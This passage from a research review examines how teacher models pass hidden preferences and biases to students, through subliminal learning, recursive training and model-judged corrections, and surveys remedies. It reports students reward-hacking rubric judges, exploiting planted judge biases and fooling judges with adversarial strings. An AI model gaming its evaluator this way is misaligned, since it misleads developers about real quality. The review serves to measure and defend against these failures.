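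The student of the teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and the student of the teacher that preferred eagles chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than 3 points each, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A teacher that rewrites a student's drafts could therefore pass on a preference even if every rewrite is accurate.

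Other researchers have since repeated the number experiment, with mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. For a few animals, though, training made Qwen less likely to name its teacher's favorite.

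The effect also depends on training settings. Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1 percent under Qwen's usual prompt.

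Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA is responsible. With about 25,800 training examples, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3 percent of the time. But penalizing large weight changes and adding more data also strengthened the effect, and full training could produce it with far more examples. Feng and colleagues conclude that restricting how much a student can change makes it more likely to pick up a hidden preference. Developers often use such restrictions to limit unwanted side effects, as Yakovleva and colleagues did when training on local edits.

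*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a shared starting point matters. They used small Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Teachers that preferred a particular animal wrote numbers, and the researchers counted how many students trained on those numbers ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than every control student.

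| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median shift among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared start, but it is much stronger with one. Small shifts like those in the last row may explain why some experiments find no transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

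Using different models for the teacher and student offers less protection in other kinds of training. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, students built on the teacher's model did not consistently acquire its animal preference more strongly than other students did. The teacher's probabilities for animal names carried much of the preference, even though those names never appeared in the text. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that transfer between model families grew with the amount of data. In one test, the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of that name from its output. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples then ranked GPT first when asked about its identity.

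A score carries much less information than text or probabilities, so the effect is small in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge told or trained to love one animal scored the results. The students' preferences shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, changing the relative probability of two animals' names by roughly 7 percent. Kim and Choi detected no shift when the judge came from a different model family.

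The researchers planted nearly all of these preferences deliberately, and most were as simple as a favorite animal. The experiments don't show how strongly a teacher's ordinary habits would pass through unrelated text. A visible habit such as overusing "however" probably spreads much more strongly through direct imitation.

### When the student becomes the teacher

Developers can use a trained student to teach the next one, so a bias can change in each generation, depending on what that generation adds. Suppose a model writes "however" in 30 percent of the places where "but" would do just as well, and each new student learns the word frequencies of its training text exactly.

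| What happens in each generation | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student imitates the previous model's text | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Half the training text is human writing that uses "however" 10% of the time | 30% | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| A teacher replaces 30% of the remaining "but"s in the previous model's text | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
| The previous model writes at a temperature of 0.6 | 30% | 20% | 9% | 2% |
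| The same, but the first model uses "however" 60% of the time | 60% | 66% | 76% | 87% |

The bias stays constant if each student copies the previous model faithfully and nothing else changes. Adding fresh human text to the training data moves the bias back toward the human rate. Sampling the training data from the teacher at a low temperature makes majority habits more frequent at the expense of minority ones.

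Correction can make the habit grow even if the teacher never changes. In the third row, the teacher replaces the same share of "but"s each round, working on drafts that already contain the previous round's replacements. If every round started with new drafts by a model without the habit, the figure would stay at 30 percent. Mixing in human text would limit the growth but might not stop it.

The table leaves out what a student already knows, which can help it outgrow a teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this over several steps by having each student label data for a larger one. On chess puzzles, the final student did better than one trained directly on the smallest model's labels. The gains were small on language questions, and there were none in predicting human preferences. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any particular bias faded.

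*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracked bias directly in a model repeatedly trained on generated text. The model was tested on identifying people's occupations from their biographies, and the gap between its success rates for men and women was about 10 before training. The gap reached 15 to 20 under recursive training on generated text, but stayed at roughly 11 to 13 when the model trained on human writing. It generally grew before the model's score on a general knowledge test fell significantly, so a developer who watched only that score could miss the change.

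*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), which follows gender bias through three generations of generated instructions, cites a similar result from a 2024 study. In that study, having models repeatedly continue text amplified bias by 15 to 30 percent over several generations.

The models in these experiments labeled examples, continued text or wrote new instructions. None of the experiments used corrections, so the results can't show whether a false correction or stylistic preference builds up as the table suggests. Ji and colleagues' three rounds of training on Aligner's rewrites come closer to testing this, but the gains in safety and helpfulness don't show whether the model also picked up more of the corrector's tendencies each round.

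## Finding and reducing inherited errors

After training a student model, a developer can have the teacher model correct the student's new drafts and count the edits. A falling count shows that the student's writing has moved closer to the teacher's standards, but not that it has improved, because the teacher also produced the corrections the student was trained on.

### Why fewer corrections prove little

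Suppose a student writes a draft with five faults. The teacher repairs four of them and misses the fifth, a wrong departure time. It also deletes two hedges that the facts require and changes two acceptable "but"s to "however". That makes eight corrections, while a careful human editor would make five. After training, the teacher's count could fall to six in several ways:

| What the student does differently | Teacher's corrections | Human corrections |
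|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 8 | 5 |
| Avoids two of the faults | 6 | 3 |
| Leaves out both hedges | 6 | 7 |
| Writes "however" instead of "but" twice | 6 | 5 |
| Replaces two muddled sentences with clear ones that give wrong times | 6 | 5 |

Only the student that avoids two faults has improved, but the teacher's count can't distinguish it from the others.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much of a student model's rising score was real. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with a model judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met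 and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions over the course of training.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS 120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A better judge also can't make up for missing criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4 percent of prompts, judges who compared answers without the list of criteria preferred the model from before training. Training had made the model's answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

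Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar split when they trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The training judge's score then climbed to 72 percent, while the other judge's score fell from its peak of 31.2 percent. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would keep the two curves the same distance apart. But the second judge's errors might also change as the student's writing changes, so a second model can point to a possible problem but can't replace human readers.

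### Comparing drafts before and after training

A more reliable comparison uses human corrections. The developer holds out some prompts from training, and the student writes a draft for each one before training and another afterward. The developer shuffles the drafts so that nobody knows which were written before training. The teacher corrects all of them, and so do human editors who can't see the teacher's corrections. Because editors often disagree about what needs changing, each draft should have at least two, and another person should decide whether an edit was necessary if only the teacher or only the editors made it. The developer can then count the real faults in each draft, the faults the teacher missed, and the false corrections it made.

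Sorting the human corrections by type distinguishes the last two students in the table. If the student has replaced muddled sentences with wrong times, corrections of facts rise from one to three while other corrections fall from four to two. If it has switched to "however", the corrections don't change, because editors accept both "however" and the word it replaced. The developer has to find this kind of adopted preference by counting how often the teacher's preferred forms appear in the drafts before and after training.

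A student can lower the count by writing less, so the developer should report corrections both per draft and per 100 words, and compare drafts of similar length. If the student revises or continues people's writing, the sample should include writers from different groups, and the editors should know their dialects. If human corrections fall from 5 to 4 per draft for 90 percent of the texts but rise from 5 to 8 for the rest, which are all in one dialect, the average still falls from 5 to 4.4.

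Any training can change how a student writes, so the developer can also train a second copy of the student, as a control, on human corrections of the same drafts. A habit that appears only in the student trained on the teacher's corrections probably came from the teacher.

*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) evaluates a correcting model with a method that would also suit a teacher model. A judge sees the original text with a model's correction and a human's, without knowing which is which, so an unusual but valid edit can still get credit. The model is also given 5,000 texts that people have already corrected and that should need no changes. The evaluation reports improvement, harm, coverage and the preservation of clean text together. Any of these alone could mislead. For example, a model that never edits anything does no harm, but it doesn't improve any text either. The judge is GPT-5 Mini,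 so people would still need to check a sample of its decisions.

A developer can also test whether the comparison works by planting a known error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that students exploited six of eight biases planted in model judges, and that an auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six of those runs. Similarly, a developer could make a teacher delete hedges, train a small student on its corrections, and check whether the comparison shows the student hedging less.

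### How many texts an audit needs

Finding a teacher's errors takes less work before a student is trained on them. An audit of a teacher that gives scores starts with essays that people have already marked. The developer calculates the signed bias for each trait, then separately for short and long texts and for different groups of writers.

Kucia and colleagues used the bootstrap to work out how many essays it takes to detect an average bias. They started with five essays and calculated the difference between the model's score and the human score for each. They drew five of those differences at random, allowing repeats, and took the average. They did this 10,000 times and found the range containing the middle 95 percent of the averages. If that range included zero, the bias could be due to chance, so they added five more essays and tried again. They recorded the first sample size at which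 the range excluded zero.

With either prompt, five essays were enough to detect the bias in Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores, which were about a point too low. When the prompt included the full scoring guide, the model's overall scores on the American school essays had a bias of only −0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. For content scores in one set of essays by learners of English, the researchers detected no bias even with all 6,508 essays.

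An approximate formula shows why the numbers differ so much. If b is the average bias and s is the standard deviation of the differences between model and human scores, the required number of essays is about

n = (1.96 × s ÷ b)²

The published figures imply an s of about 0.63 for grammar and 0.86 for the overall score. The formula then gives 2 essays for grammar and about 1,100 for the overall score. Halving the bias quadruples the number of essays needed.

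Five essays are too few for a real audit. If all five differences have the same sign, the range always excludes zero, and an unbiased scorer would produce that result by chance about one time in 16. Checking again after every five essays makes a false alarm more likely, so it is safer to choose the sample size in advance. Measuring a bias also takes more essays than detecting it. Five essays would show that Llama is harsh on grammar, but the estimate could easily be off by half a point. Estimating the bias to within a tenth of a point would take about 150 essays.

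Suppose a teacher model wrongly changes 30 percent of acceptable sentences that contain a hedge and 10 percent of those that don't. An audit of 60 acceptable sentences of each kind would detect the difference about 80 percent of the time. But a developer who tests 20 features this way can expect about one false alarm, so any pattern needs checking on new sentences.

### Why an offset repairs scores but not edits

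Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring a scorer's average bias on a small sample and subtracting it from every score. This makes student essay scores more accurate. For example, adding about a point to Llama's grammar scores would make their average match the human average. In reinforcement learning, the correction usually makes no difference because a constant deduction from every score already cancels out.

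An offset can't repair corrected text. Suppose a teacher makes ten edits per draft, and on average two of them are false. Subtracting two gives the right average number of faults, but it doesn't indicate which edits are false, so the student still imitates text that contains them.

The developer has to repair particular edits. If an audit shows that the teacher deletes necessary hedges, the developer can restore them in the corrected texts and exclude those deletions from the edit count. A simple rule like this would also restore some hedges the teacher was right to delete, so people need to check a sample of the results.

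### Whether several judges are better than one

A developer who doubts one model's judgment might ask several models and follow the majority. This works well when the models make unrelated mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this approach with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer.

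For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this figure above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other collections, the majority did worse than the best single judge.

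Choosing more varied judges didn't help. A panel with the best judge from each developer was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, and Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers, had the most similar errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and other standard ways of combining them, but the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't explain the shared errors.

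Ambiguous sentences might explain some of this correlation, but even when at least 80 percent of people agreed on the answer, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. These were classification tasks, so the correlation could be higher or lower when models correct prose, but the similarity of the essay edits in Abdulhai and colleagues' study suggests that it would still be substantial.

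Even the effective number of votes can overstate how useful a panel is for this purpose. It measures how well averaging cancels errors that differ between judges, but averaging doesn't cancel a preference that every judge shares. For example, if nine teachers all delete "usually", they will vote unanimously to delete it.

A panel of judges is still useful for deciding what people should check. When Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent when they were unanimous. A developer could send the disagreements to human editors first, along with a random sample of the unanimous decisions to catch errors the judges share.

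### Changing how a model scores

A reward model allows a more direct repair. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the last step of the model, where it turns its internal representation of a text into a score. The representation is a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

To reduce a preference for length, the researchers first find the direction c in which h tends to move as answers get longer. They learn this from pairs of ordinary answers and from answers that they have rewritten to be longer or shorter. They then remove some of the part of w that lies along c:

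new w = w − λ × (w · c ÷ c · c) × c

When λ is 1, moving h along c no longer changes the score. The researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. They prepare similar edits for verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, emoji and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). For each new set of answers, the method selects the attributes that affect the scores most, without using human labels.

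Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models and measured how often each gave the better of two answers the higher score. On average, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The 18-point gain only raised accuracy from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, about the same as random guessing. On pairs where style conflicts with the preferred answer, the edit removed much of the reward models' misleading preference but didn't make them good judges of quality.

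The edit also affected the students. When Qwen3 4B trained on the original scores of one reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited scores it grew only to 285 words, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers slightly higher. A small Llama model trained on the edited scores gave shorter, less sycophantic answers of about the same quality.

This doesn't settle how much weight length should get. The held-out preferences limit what the method can correct, and the people or models that supplied them may have favored longer answers themselves. The method also requires someone to name each attribute in advance, and it needs a model whose score is a weighted sum, which a teacher that writes corrections doesn't have.

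Another approach is to retrain the judge on its known mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers found short strings of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. During student training, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses seen with the original judge did not recur. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

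### Filtering corrections and keeping good text

When the student learns by imitation, a developer can remove doubtful corrections before training. *JELV* (2025) does this for grammar. Four language models propose corrections for 38,692 sentences, and another model judges whether each edit is valid. This strict filter reduces the average number of corrections per sentence from 11.54 to 3.90.

A filter can also leave the data more biased. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 corrections, of which 700 are right, 150 are random false corrections and 150 needlessly change another word to "however". The filter keeps 90 percent of the right corrections and rejects 80 percent of the random false ones, but it has the same bias toward "however" and keeps all 150 of those changes. That leaves 630 right corrections, 30 random errors and 150 needless changes to "however". The share of right corrections rises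 from 70 to 78 percent, but the share of "however" changes also rises, from 15 to 18.5 percent. Keeping only the edits that recur across several samples from one model, as Goto and colleagues do, carries the same risk, because a model's habitual errors recur more reliably than its random ones.

Removing stylistic edits doesn't always help either. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) describes training a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to correct machine translations. GPT-5.2 classified the training examples, and the researchers removed those whose corrections were stylistic or retranslated the sentence, leaving 3,818 of 5,728. They trained a second copy on a random selection of the same size, which let them separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data. They scored translations by the number of edits still needed to reach a reference translation, relative to its length, so lower is better.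 The untouched translations scored 24.98, those corrected by the model trained on random examples 26.37, and those corrected by the model trained on filtered examples 26.74. Both models made the translations worse, and filtering gave no advantage. The remaining corrections of accuracy and fluency varied widely, which suggests that style was not the main problem in this data.

A simpler remedy is to keep error-free sentences in the training data. Developers who train correction models from scratch often discard these sentences because such models tend to correct too little, but large language models tend to correct too much. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) therefore turns each training pair into two. One maps "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", and the other maps "Alice has a cat" to itself. This requires no additional human work.

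Any error in the correction carries over to the second example. If the teacher missed the ferry's wrong departure time, the new pair trains the model to leave the wrong time alone. If the teacher deleted a necessary hedge, the pair presents the text without the hedge as finished. When a model makes the corrections, it is better to use drafts that the teacher left unchanged and a person has confirmed were acceptable.

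### Using a trusted checker during training

A developer may have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use on every draft. To test whether occasional use would be enough, Egashira and colleagues ran arithmetic experiments that alternated between a checker with a deliberate error and one that was always right.

Using the correct checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough when the error would otherwise have made the student's accuracy level off too early. The student learned more slowly but kept improving. When the error would have caused a collapse, the same schedule only delayed it. Preventing the collapse required using the correct checker every 2 steps.

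In most cases the student kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. After that, the student learns only from the training steps that use the correct checker, which doesn't penalize a habit that doesn't make answers wrong. In prose, a trusted fact checker could keep a student accurate without stopping it from overusing "however".

Checking arithmetic correctly takes almost no effort when it is automated, but it would take people a long time. The main experiments used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, so people checking every tenth step would have to read 12,800 answers. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,070 hours. Checking every second step would take more than 5,300 hours.

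Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no trusted checker. Their training judge grades each answer against a list of criteria, and at every step they leave a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward. They leave out the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, so the answers can still be compared fairly. A student model that has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion is therefore not always rewarded for using it.

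With half the criteria left out, the independent judge gave the 8-billion-parameter student an average score of 57.4 percent on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4 percent for ordinary training. On medical questions the gain was 2 points. But the ordinary run had reached 67.5 percent on science near step 200 before it declined, so stopping there would have helped much more than leaving out criteria and continuing to train.

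### Stopping and asking experts again

A developer needs a measure other than the training score to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that doesn't require another judge. The student writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the student's probability of producing those answers drops when the criteria are removed. The drop gets smaller as the student learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, the drop stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score was still rising at or near the end of training.

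In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) go further and repair the reward after training stops. A student trains against a cheap judge until an expert's scores of the student's work start to fall. The expert then writes feedback on the student's latest work, the researchers use it to update the judge, and training continues. They use the latest work because a judge that was accurate on the student's early drafts can be wrong about later ones. They also found it difficult to undo the damage once a student had trained too long.

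They tested this on Qwen3 8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments in AI safety. The cheap judge was based on the same model as the student. Like Burns and colleagues, they measured the share of a gap recovered, here the gap between the student before training and a copy trained directly on the expert's scores:

| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
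|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Written guidance or examples in its prompt | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Training on the expert's written assessments | 80 to 100% | 100% |

Changing the judge's prompt took little effort, but it didn't help with the experiment plans at all. For stories, the first update to the judge's written guidance produced most of the gain. Training the judge worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's written reasoning. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps after every update. This is a reason to collect human corrections or comments rather than ratings. The developer could train the judge on the human corrections from a comparison before and after training, but would then need new drafts for the next comparison.

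For stories, recovering 80 percent of the gap took roughly 7,500 expert assessments, up to 20 times fewer than training on the expert directly. At ten minutes per story, a person would need 1,250 hours to make that many. The expert in these experiments was a stronger Claude model, whose judgments counted as correct by definition. The results show that an inexpensive judge can perform about as well as an expert, but it will also learn any bias the expert has.

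### Costs and untested errors

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. Just seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defense against exploitable errors while a student was training. The remedies in this section have similar gaps:

| Remedy | Human labels needed | Not tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting an average offset | About 150 marked essays per trait for an estimate within 0.1 points | False corrections in text |
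| Majority vote of several judges | None to run, but a marked sample to measure shared errors | Errors a student can exploit during training |
| BiasReducer | None beyond existing preference data | Missed factual errors, dialect bias, false corrections in text |
| Filtering with another model | None | Preferences that the filter shares with the teacher |
| Adding examples that need no change | None beyond existing corrections | Systematic errors in a model's corrections |
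| Trusted checker every 10 or 2 steps | 12,800 or 64,000 answers, if people do the checking | Naturally occurring errors, any error in prose |
| Leaving out criteria at random | None | Biases that affect every criterion, edit counts |
| Renewed expert feedback | Roughly 7,500 assessments for stories | Biases of human experts, false corrections in text |
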